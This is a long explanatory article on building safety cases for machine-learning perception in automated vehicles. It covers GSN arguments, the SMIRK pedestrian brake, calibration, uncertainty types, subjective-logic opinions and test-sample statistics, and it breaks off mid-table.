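# How confidence in machine-learning components carries into runtime safety cases for autonomous vehicles

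## Safety cases for vehicles that use machine learning

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are long established in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where developers usually have to produce one before a system enters service and regulators rely on it to certify the system. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments of the same form about other properties, such as security or reliability. Developers of automated vehicles have adopted safety cases, but part of what their vehicles do depends on neural networks, whose behaviour nobody specified in advance.

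A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. In *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge define a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as the concrete facts available about the system, such as test results and reviews. The argument connects the two. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a rule that leads from what engineers know or assume to the claim under examination. For example, if a test report covers 2,440 traffic cones, someone still has to explain why the results are relevant to the cones a vehicle will meet next winter.

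Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, most often in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, a claim is a *goal*, the reasoning that divides it into smaller claims is a *strategy*, and an item of evidence is a *solution*. Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. GSN has two kinds of link. A "supported by" link runs from a goal to whatever backs it, and an "in context of" link attaches the information a reader needs to interpret the goal.

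### An emergency brake as an example

A car's emergency braking might depend on a neural network that marks people and traffic cones in images from a forward-facing camera. Two published systems, both tested only in simulation, provide real numbers for this kind of detector. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK and published a complete safety case for its learned part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Herd and Heinemann worked with a detector of construction cones in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

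In SMIRK, the chain from sensor to brake starts when the radar detects an object ahead. Software then computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present motion. If less than four seconds remain, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules reject physically absurd detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The brake manager sends its signal only if the detection passes both checks, and in this version the signal is always for full braking power. A highly automated car also has planning software that weighs braking against steering around the obstacle, but the planner too can only use what perception reports.

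A safety case for the example might start with these five boxes:

1. Goal: the car brakes in time for people and cones in its path.
2. Context of that goal: rural single-lane roads, clear daytime weather, speeds up to 70 km/h.
3. Strategy: argue separately over detection, the decision to brake, and the brakes.
4. Lower goal, one of several under the strategy: the detector misses at most 7% of people and cones within 50 metres.
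5. Solution: the report of a test on images that played no part in training.

The 7% limit comes from SMIRK, where it applies only to pedestrians. The context box describes the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of road, weather, light, traffic and speed conditions the system is designed to drive in. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept theirs very small. The road is empty except for at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a fixed direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The sun is overhead and the sensors are free of dirt. The safety case was still large, which suggests that a robotaxi in city traffic would need a larger one.

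SMIRK's developers found that the detector could cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by reporting one who is not there, which makes the car brake hard for no reason (ghost braking). They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe and ghost braking as harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system missed but cannot counteract an unwanted emergency stop. The requirements therefore limit both errors, with false alarms held to 0.1% per image within 80 metres. The reasoning about control assumes a driver, and in a car without one, nobody can correct a miss.

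To check such limits, developers need images with known answers. People or software label each image with the position of every pedestrian or cone, and these labels serve as the *ground truth*, the correct answer against which to compare the network's output. Some of the images go into training, which fits the network to the examples, and the developers hold others back for tests. A real object that the network fails to report is a *false negative*. *Recall* is the share of real objects that it does report:

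recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Herd and Heinemann's cone detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in its design-time test, a recall of 95.66%. A simulator can provide the ground truth for such a test because the program that draws the scene also sets each cone's position, but no ground truth is available while the car is driving on the road.

### Why the network counts as a black box

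A reviewer can check conventional software against its specification and trace a failure to the lines of code that caused it. Neither works for a machine-learning pedestrian detector. Engineers call the detector a black box because its inner workings give them no usable safety evidence, so they judge it by its inputs and outputs.

Machine-learning components are hard to specify. Nobody can write a rule, in terms of pixels, that covers every pedestrian, in any clothing, at any angle, or partly hidden by a van. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements against which they build and test it. They add that machine-learning developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the data. This is convenient for common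 cases but a serious problem for rare ones, which include safety incidents. Engineers can specify the form of the output. One requirement in the guidance is that the box drawn around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole person. This is precise and easy to test, but only on images where someone has already marked the person, because it doesn't define what counts as a pedestrian.

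Inspecting the network's weights, the very long list of numbers it consists of, does not help much either. A reviewer could check every one without learning whether the detector will miss a child in a dark coat. Lee and colleagues, writing mainly about generative and frontier AI, conclude that safety arguments that depend on understanding a component's internal workings cannot fully apply to large neural networks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) warned in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that some vision algorithms may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety.

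A typical mathematical proof about a neural network establishes that its answer for one particular image stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues observe that such a guarantee, for changes below 0.06 for example, gives a user little information about how the detector will perform in rain. Bloomfield and colleagues deny that this property provides evidence for the robustness of the whole system.

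The AMLAS guidance asks developers to monitor a model's internal states as well as its outputs during operation, since both can reveal erroneous behaviour. An unusual internal state can therefore raise an alarm, so the term "black box" slightly overstates how opaque the model is. But inspecting the weights will not support the claim that the detector misses at most 7%.

### The evidence that remains

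AMLAS, which a group at the University of York developed, has become a common pattern for arguing about a learned component from the outside. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and ends with a GSN argument template for developers to fill in. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK and had to produce 34 such documents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) covers an object detector for automated valet parking whose safety argument uses the same kind of pattern.

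Much of the evidence concerns data. The guidance calls for data that is relevant to the ODD, complete, balanced and accurate, but states that completeness cannot be achieved for most practical systems. In its example, a recogniser for 43 road signs must work at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of occlusion, and these factors alone give 16,856 combinations to cover. Accuracy depends on the labels, and people can mislabel data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

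Testing comes next and uses separate sets of images. Developers use one set to build the model and another to check it. Independent testers use a third set, the verification data, which the developers must not see. If the developers knew which of these images the model failed on, they could train it to handle those images without fixing the general weakness. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues separated the sets by human figure, so the child figure in their simulator's catalogue appeared only in the verification data.

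The verification results show why a single overall figure is weak evidence. Within 50 metres, the detector alone missed a pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%, far below the 7% limit. However, recall was only 84% in the 1,031 images of partly hidden pedestrians. That group also had 165 misses, which suggests that nearly all the close-range failures involved people partly out of view. Adding the check for unfamiliar images cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2%. The system still met the requirement, but that result alone would not reveal that a safety mechanism had increased the misses nearly eighteenfold.

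Robustness checks test whether performance holds when the input changes in ways likely to occur on the road, such as blur from dirt on a lens, a new pose, or different light. Tests of the integrated system come next. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, so even immediate detection left too little distance to avoid a collision. Even a true claim about the detector is therefore not enough to establish that the car is safe. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and it explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to that component are the right ones.

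All of this took place in a simulator with eight human figures, and Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Data from the road would be the most direct evidence of how a detector performs in use, but large amounts of it arrive only after the developers have made the safety case and the car is in service.

### Fixed and dynamic cases

In the older industries, an approved safety case stays largely unchanged until the next design change or certification cycle. Belle and colleagues warn that such a static case may become obsolete or inaccurate after deployment. Herd and Heinemann give reasons to expect this with learned components: developers have finite data and an incomplete understanding of the conditions of use, the data a vehicle meets can drift away from the data its network was trained on, and new technology can overturn assumptions about the surrounding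 system. For example, a highway authority might switch to cones of a different colour, while the car's approved safety case would still rely on tests with the old ones.

AMLAS already requires developers to monitor their key assumptions. In one of its examples, a pedestrian detector is suitable only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. This changes the car's behaviour but not the safety case. In a *dynamic assurance case*, operating data also change the safety case itself, either its content or the confidence in its claims. Herd and Heinemann credit the idea to Denney, Pai and Habli, who presented "dynamic safety cases" in 2015. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists several names the idea has since gone by, including through-life assurance, runtime certification and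 evolving safety cases. For the cone detector, Herd and Heinemann attached a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold, to the claim about the model's performance. The result raises or lowers the confidence in that claim every ten camera frames.

Suppose that a bad stretch of road lowers confidence in the claim that the detector misses at most 7%. Confidence in the higher-level claim that the car brakes in time should then fall by an amount that depends on what else supports that claim, and on whether that support would fail under the same conditions.

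The runtime information may also be unreliable. The cone monitor compares the detector's output with the true positions of the cones, which are available in the simulator but not on a road. Herd and Heinemann note that their method depends heavily on accurate runtime data and well-chosen thresholds. The daylight example has the same weakness. If the light sensor reads too high at dusk, the car keeps driving and the computed confidence stays high, even though the assumption behind it has failed.

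## What confidence means in a safety case

People who work on learned components use the word "confidence" for three quantities: the score a network attaches to a single detection, the reliability of the component over many detections, and the strength of the grounds for believing a claim about the component. A safety case is about the grounds for its claims. But the score is the only one of the three that a car can read directly from the network while driving, so people are tempted to use it in place of the others.

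### Scores, reliability and assurance

A pedestrian detector draws a box around part of an image and gives the box a number called the *model score*, for example 0.92. The detector reports only boxes that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold it finds more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) points out that a claim in an assurance case therefore concerns the model at one particular threshold.

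*Component reliability* is the probability that a component behaves correctly under stated conditions of use. One measure for a pedestrian detector is the share of pedestrians it finds on rural roads in clear daylight. Tests can only estimate this share.

*Assurance confidence* is how strongly the argument and its evidence justify believing a claim, such as the claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians. Definitions differ a little. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines it as trust in the validity of the argument itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with cyber misuse rather than driving, treats it as a degree of belief that the top-level claim is true. Confidence can differ between the two definitions because a claim may be true even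 when the argument for it is poor.

Suppose the car with the emergency brake drives into fog, and the detector marks a signpost as a pedestrian with a score of 0.92. The detector's reliability in fog depends on many such detections, and it may well be poor. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only, tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and saw performance fall by as much as 62.9%, with the largest loss at night. The safety case covers clear daylight and contains no evidence about fog, so assurance confidence is also low, however high the detector's score.

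Confidence scores are even less useful for missed detections. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian in the fog, the braking software receives no bounding box and therefore no score, even though the claim in the safety case is about exactly these misses.

Suppose a new detector would find 99 of every 100 pedestrians, but its developers have tested it on only 20 and it found them all. The detector is very reliable, but nobody has good grounds for saying so yet, since a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten would also find all 20 about 12% of the time. High scores from the detector on those 20 images would not resolve this doubt, because they come from the component whose reliability is in question.

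### Calibration

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Networks are not automatically calibrated. Many compute their scores with the softmax function, which turns raw outputs into numbers that add up to one and so look like probabilities. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that these numbers do not necessarily indicate the probability of being correct. Machine-learning theory assumes, among other things, that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data, but in practice they often don't.

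Imagine a test on a clear day in which a detector reports 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 and 100 with a score of 0.6. If 90 of the higher-scoring boxes and 60 of the others are correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated on this test. In fog it again reports 100 boxes at each score, but only 70 and 50 are correct. A common summary of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Developers sort the detections into bins by score, measure the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct detections, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. For the foggy test:

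ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.15

On the clear day the ECE is zero. Mahin and colleagues also used ECE and found the smallest mismatch in the YOLO family of detectors, which includes the cone detector from the first section.

The developers could correct the scores by replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.5 whenever there is fog. The ECE would drop to zero, but the detector would not find any more pedestrians. If there were 300 pedestrians in the foggy images and each correct box marks a different one, the detector would miss the same 180 before and after the correction. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a real case in which Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated detectors and tested them on foggy street scenes. The scores became more trustworthy, but fog still made the detectors worse at locating objects. Correcting the scores is also difficult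 in practice because the usual methods need labelled data from the same conditions, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes. A developer who had plenty of labelled fog data could already have tested the detector in fog.

Confidence scores can be useful even if they aren't probabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two measures for a system that has a safe fallback, such as slowing down, whenever the score is low. The *remaining error rate* is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong with a score above the threshold, and the *remaining accuracy rate* is the share it gets right with a score above the threshold. Developers need both figures because a car that treated every prediction as uncertain would have a remaining error rate of zero but would always be in its fallback. On a set of German traffic signs, some methods kept the error rate below 0.1% with an accuracy rate above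 80%. The two best methods performed about equally well, but one generally produced lower scores, so a threshold of 0.7 for that method was roughly equivalent to 0.9 for the other. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a requirement should limit the two rates rather than prescribe a score, and that developers must look for a suitable threshold again each time they retrain the model.

### Kinds of uncertainty

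Writers on safety commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* (or aleatoric) uncertainty is randomness in the process itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who appears unpredictably in the lane. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more information can reduce. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of an autonomous car that engineers know only to have a mass between 950 and 1,050 kg, an uncertainty they could reduce by weighing it. Whether the cone detector finds the next cone is largely an aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about its long-run miss rate is epistemic, because the rate is a fixed quantity that the developers know imperfectly.

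Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add *ontological* uncertainty, or unknown unknowns, where the model leaves out something relevant and nobody is aware of it. They imagine a universe that seems to contain two planets. An observer can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which they describe as known unknowns, by estimating the planets' positions more precisely. Then a third planet disturbs the orbits, and both the equations and the statistics turn out to be wrong.

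Belle and colleagues equate epistemic uncertainty with unknown unknowns and aleatory uncertainty with known unknowns. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is narrower than common usage, in which the unweighed car is a standard case even though everyone knows what is missing. The difference affects their claim that the developer of an assurance case can usually neither model nor measure epistemic uncertainty. The claim is plausible for unknown unknowns but wrong for a miss rate estimated from a sample, for which ordinary statistical methods give an interval.

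These schemes differ on whether sampling error is epistemic or aleatory, so a reader has to check what each source includes under each term. Gansch and Adee count the gap between an observed frequency and the true one as epistemic, while Bloomfield and colleagues list the doubt that remains after a statistical test as aleatory.

Burton and Herd focus mainly on *assurance uncertainty*, which they define as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. In a talk on the same work, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) shortens this to a "lack of confidence in assurance arguments". Assurance uncertainty includes doubts about the evidence, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, whether the claim is the right one to make, and whether the argument will remain valid.

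Part of the uncertainty in a safety case is that developers don't know how far their estimated failure rate is from the rate on the road. A simple estimate gives every test sample equal weight, so it can be wrong when the road has a different mix of situations. SMIRK's detector missed 16% of partly hidden pedestrians and apparently almost no others, but such pedestrians appeared in only about 1% of its close-range test images. If one pedestrian in five were partly hidden, the same detector would miss about 3.2% of all pedestrians, and if about 44% were partly hidden, it would exceed its 7% limit.

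Burton and Herd sort such doubts using a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are the randomness of the world, the statistical confidence of a measurement, the completeness and validity of the evidence, and knowledge of how the whole system is structured. A confidence interval deals with the two lowest levels. Developers might know the interval for a network's measured robustness and still be unable to show that the measurement is relevant to the claim, or that their samples are independent draws from the conditions of use. At the highest level, uncertainty can't be reliably quantified, only judged qualitatively. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect that some assurance uncertainty will always remain because the environment and the system are too complex to remove it.

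Some methods keep statistical doubt separate from other kinds. Bloomfield and colleagues start with a claim and its statistical confidence, list further reasons for doubt (*defeaters*), and then adjust the confidence to account for them. They admit that the calculation is "very much a research topic" and that in many situations engineers will simply judge that the defeaters no longer matter. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives an example of a doubt that no formula accounts for. If a reliability claim rests on a long run of trials without a failure, the evidence must also show that the testers saw no other failures, since otherwise they could have picked out their best run.

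### Opinions as numbers

Subjective logic, the method that Herd and Heinemann used for their cone detector, gives doubt a number of its own. A *binomial opinion* about a statement has four parts: belief *b* that it is true, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one. The base rate is the probability someone would assign to the statement without any evidence, often 0.5. With *r* observations in favour of the statement and *s* against it:

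b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

*W* is a prior weight (usually 2) that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. The expected value of the opinion is *b* + *a*·*u*, so the base rate *a* determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the statement.

Every such opinion matches a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate from 0 to 1 is. Its two parameters are α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, these are r + 1 and s + 1. The curve is flat when there is no evidence and becomes a narrow peak when there is a lot.

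Herd and Heinemann entered the 2,334 cones the detector found as *r* and the 106 it missed as *s*. The sum *r* + *s* + *W* is 2,442, which gives an opinion of about (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). The table lists this opinion alongside those for the detector that passed a test with only 20 objects and an untested one.

| Test result | b | d | u | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,334 found, 106 missed | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.956 |
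| 20 found, none missed | 0.909 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.955 |
| No test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two tested detectors have almost the same expected recall, but the uncertainty is more than a hundred times larger for the one given the small test. For the cone detector, 95% of the Beta distribution lies between a recall of about 94.8% and 96.4%. For the detector given the small test, there is still a 22% probability that recall is below 93%, which would break a 7% limit on misses.

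The literature on subjective logic gives "confidence" another meaning. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating performance in particular situations, uses the word for 1 − u, where u is uncertainty. This measures how much evidence there is, not whether that evidence is favorable. A detector that found 106 cones and missed 2,334 would have the same confidence in this sense as the real detector.

Another problem is that Herd and Heinemann attach the cone opinion to their claim about the model's performance, but hits and misses are evidence for a different statement, that the detector will find any given cone. If the claim is that the detector misses at most 7% of cones, the probability that it is false is less than one in a million under the Beta distribution. If the limit is 3% instead, the probability that the claim is true is less than one in a thousand. Belief is 0.956 in both cases. Here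 *b* is an estimate of component reliability, and turning it into confidence in the claim requires comparing it with the limit.

The uncertainty *u* of 0.001 equals 2/2,442, so it depends only on the number of cones in the test. It covers sampling error, the chance that the 2,440 cones misrepresent the population they were drawn from, but leaves out whether simulated cones look like real ones, whether the labels are right and whether the test contained any snow. With ten times as many cones from the same simulator, *u* would fall to 0.00008, but the developers would know no more about winter roads. Herd and Heinemann recognise the problem and add uncertainty to the opinion by hand to allow for insufficient knowledge of the dataset's quality.

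### Whether a probability distribution is enough

A statistician might object that *u* is superfluous, because a probability distribution over the failure rate is already narrow when there is much evidence and wide when there is little. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that Bayesian models commonly represent epistemic uncertainty in probabilistic form. The formula α + β = W/u supports the objection, since anyone who knows *W* and *a* can use it to convert an opinion into a Beta distribution and back without losing information. Herd and Heinemann accept that subjective logic does not replace probability theory. They argue for it on practical grounds, because it shows the uncertainty of every claim in the argument and has standard rules for combining opinions. A reviewer who sees only the expected values 0.956 and 0.955 cannot tell the large test from the small one. This is a good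 reason not to rely on a single probability, but a full distribution would also show the difference.

Burton and Herd quote a deeper argument for a separate term from Dow. Probability is measurable only if people know the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them, and nobody knows this for an open road. On this view, expressing doubt about the test set as a probability would be falsely precise, and leaving some belief uncommitted is more honest. But the uncommitted belief, *u*, is also a number. Once an engineer sets it to 0.2, the opinion corresponds to one particular Beta distribution, which has the precision that was supposed to be unavailable.

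The numbers can also be misleading. Suppose an engineer doubts whether the simulated cones resemble real ones and moves a fifth of the belief and disbelief in the cone opinion into uncertainty. The result is about (0.765, 0.035, 0.201), with an expected value of 0.865. A test with only eight cones would produce the same opinion, so this seemingly moderate adjustment cancels nearly all of the 2,440 observations. The usual rule for combining independent evidence adds the counts, so another 1,000 cones from the same simulator would bring *u* back down to 0.002, even though nobody would have learned anything new about real cones.

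The statistician can handle this doubt better by keeping it separate from the test results. Say there is a 90% probability that the road resembles the test and a 10% probability that it does not, in which case every recall from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The probability that the detector misses at most 7% of cones is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.07, or about 91%. Testing on more simulated cones rightly leaves this figure unchanged, because it provides no evidence about whether the road resembles the test. The distribution of recall has a sharp peak on a low, flat base. No Beta distribution has this shape, so no single binomial opinion can express it.

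The 90% is as much a guess as the fifth was. Burton and Herd make the same complaint about quantitative methods in general, which need reliable confidence values but usually have to get them from somebody's judgement. But people can investigate the statement the 90% applies to, for instance by labelling a few thousand images from real roads and comparing the results. Subjective logic can also give confidence in a statement that people can investigate, if the argument states the resemblance as a separate assumption. Herd and colleagues give an assumption its own opinion, and the goal above the test results holds only if the assumption is true. If nobody has yet compared the simulator with a road, the opinion about the resemblance is (0, 0, 1), and a reviewer can see that this part of the argument has no evidence behind it.

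## What test and road data show about an opaque component

Using a detector's hits and misses in a test to support a claim about future driving requires statistics and several assumptions, and the assumptions are usually harder to defend.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose developers want to show that a detector fails in at most one trial in 10,000, so *p* = 0.0001, and they hope to see no failures in the test. If the true failure probability were exactly *p* and the trials were independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. For a confidence level *C* of 95%, the test must be long enough that a detector this bad would pass it at most 5% of the time:

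(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.0001 and *C* = 0.95, the answer is 29,956 trials. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is approximately 3/*p*, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many. If the detector fails once during the test, the developers need about 47,400 trials to support the same claim.

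Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% confidence here, in the classical sense, describes how hard the test would be for an unreliable system to pass. It is not a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires starting with a belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results.

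The formula requires no knowledge of how the detector works, which makes it attractive for a black box, but it does require suitable test data. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, list three conditions: the data must be new to the model, representative of the intended use and correctly labelled. For example, if the detector and the person who labelled the image both miss a dim figure at the roadside, the test records no failure.

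The trials must also be independent. A set of 30,000 images could consist of 300 views each of 100 pedestrians. If success depends mainly on the person, such as the colour of their coat, the component succeeds or fails on all the images of one person together, and the test amounts to about 100 trials. A hundred trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 3% at 95% confidence, 300 times weaker than the intended claim. SMIRK's 92,592 close-range test images showed at most eight different human figures.

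Finally, the component must stay the same. Retraining changes the network's weights and may change its failure rate, so a test of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

### What counts as a failure

An emergency braking system has many chances to detect the same pedestrian. At ten images a second, a four-second approach produces 40 images. A failure could mean a miss in one image, a miss throughout the encounter, or a collision.

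Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 7% of images, and each pedestrian appears in 40 images. If the misses are independent, the detector will practically never miss someone in all 40. But if the misses all come from people the detector cannot recognise at all, it will miss 7% of pedestrians from start to finish. Recall per image is the same in both cases, but the second detector is far more dangerous. To tell the two apart, testers need recorded sequences in which they can follow each pedestrian from image to image.

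For braking, an encounter is better counted as failed if the detector doesn't report the pedestrian early enough for the car to avoid them. Counting only misses that last for the whole encounter leaves out cases where the detector finds the pedestrian in the last ten images, when the car may have no room left to stop. Whether a report comes in time depends on speed, distance and road surface, so the same sequence of detections can be a success at 30 km/h and a failure at 70 km/h.

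Whether a collision happens depends on still more factors, since a pedestrian may step back in time or another sensor may pick up what the camera missed. Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign example, described below, accounts for this by setting a target for the component and noting that other measures in the vehicle usually reduce the probability of harm further. A collision can also follow a prompt detection, as when SMIRK detected a running pedestrian immediately but the vehicle still hit him. Of these measures, collisions are the closest to the harm that a safety case is about, but they are also by far the rarest and give little indication of which component was at fault.

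A claim such as "fails at most once in 10,000" is incomplete without a definition of one trial. Thirty thousand images are a modest dataset, but it would take a large test programme to collect the same number of independent encounters with pedestrians, each with a known outcome.

### Allowing for wrong labels and use outside the intended scope

Real test data rarely meet all of these conditions, and safety arguments often describe the shortfall without quantifying it. Kläs and colleagues instead include some of it in the calculation. Their example is a network that detects stop signs in camera images from public roads in Germany. A safety-relevant failure occurs when the network misses a stop sign and the component gives no warning that the output may be wrong. If the network reports a stop sign where there is none, the car stops unnecessarily, but this does not count against the claim.

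The target is a failure probability of at most 0.002 with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, a network with a failure probability of exactly 0.002 would miss about 200. To reach the required confidence, the network must miss fewer than 149.

The test covers German roads, but the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. If *p_test* is the upper limit on the failure rate from the test and *p_out* is the probability of use outside the scope, then:

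failure probability ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

With *p_out* = 0.0005, the test has to establish a failure rate of at most 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

The calculation treats wrong labels just as cautiously, assuming that each one hides a real failure. Developers can estimate the share of wrong labels by having several people label the same images, and this share is added to the failure rate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the network may miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149. With both allowances, the limit on the measured failure rate is 0.0005, so the network may miss only about 25 signs in 100,000 images.

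Warnings during operation can recover some of this margin. In the example, a runtime check catches 85 of 200 failures, or 42.5%, but the calculation uses only 30% because the sample is small. A GPS check can also detect that the car has left Germany. The table shows the highest failure rate that the test may establish as each factor is added.

| Factors included | Perfect labels | 0.1% of labels wrong |
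|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Warnings about likely failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check for leaving Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In this calculation, *p_out* is less well founded than the miss count, because statistics alone usually cannot provide it and it comes partly from expert judgement. It also grows over time as roads and signs change. If there is no way to detect these changes, even a perfect test result could not meet the target once *p_out* exceeds 0.002.

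Kläs and colleagues recommend more sophisticated checks for unfamiliar inputs but are wary of giving them numerical credit. Measuring how many out-of-scope inputs a check catches would require a representative sample of such inputs, which nobody has. Their calculation also does not account for biased or incomplete test data, which they plan to address later. This is a serious gap for a pedestrian detector, since a test set with too few people in fog could give a misleading failure rate even if every label were correct.

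### Weighting tests by conditions of use

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. It determines how much a known weakness, such as SMIRK's difficulty detecting partly hidden pedestrians, adds to the overall miss rate.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the operational profile with tests of local robustness, which check whether a network's answer stays correct when an input changes slightly. They estimate λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next input it receives in operation. The method has four steps:

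1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells, each so small that every input in it should have the same correct answer.
2. Use operating data to estimate the probability Op_i that the next input falls into cell *i*.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and estimate the share λ_i that the network gets wrong.
4. Add up the failure rates of the cells, weighted by how often each cell occurs, and carry the uncertainty of the estimates into the total:

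λ = Op_1 × λ_1 + Op_2 × λ_2 + … + Op_m × λ_m

One demonstration uses a network that sorts points in a square into two classes. The square is divided into 62,500 cells, and the network's average failure rate over them is 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises the rate to 0.49%, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

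The ordinary test error was much higher, at 1.80%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness, but the way they label the cells may also contribute. Many cells contain no labelled data, and for these the method treats the majority vote of the network's own predictions as the correct answer. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, its mistakes count as successes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails in regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label some of those regions.

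The upper limit they report for λ, 0.4899%, is barely above the estimate and also needs checking. With their published variance of 0.000004, their formula gives a limit of about 0.9%. The reported limit would be right if 0.000004 were the standard deviation.

Photographs have too many possible pixel values to test every cell. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers with a second network, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. On the robot, training meant to make the detector more robust reduced its average precision, a summary of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness and leave the detector less reliable.

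The weighting should transfer well to road cars, whose developers have large amounts of driving data from which to estimate a profile. The cells should transfer less well, because small changes to clear-weather images provide no evidence about fog, and developers would still have to collect and label foggy images. The method also covers only classification. It leaves localisation, tracking and the timing of detections for future work, although emergency braking depends heavily on timing.

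### Why one average is misleading

*CUBICS* divides driving into much larger groups that engineers can name. Each group, called a *situation*, is one combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. For each situation, the method computes an opinion from the detector's hits and misses. It combines these with another opinion, about how likely each situation is, into one overall opinion called the marginal. The marginal's expected value is in effect an average over the situations, weighted by how often they occur. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 driving cycles, the estimates approached the failure rates the researchers built in.

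The researchers then applied the method to real images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. They trained a YOLOv12 detector and tested it on the dataset's 10,000 validation images, counting each labelled person as one trial. The table gives some of the results.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | u |
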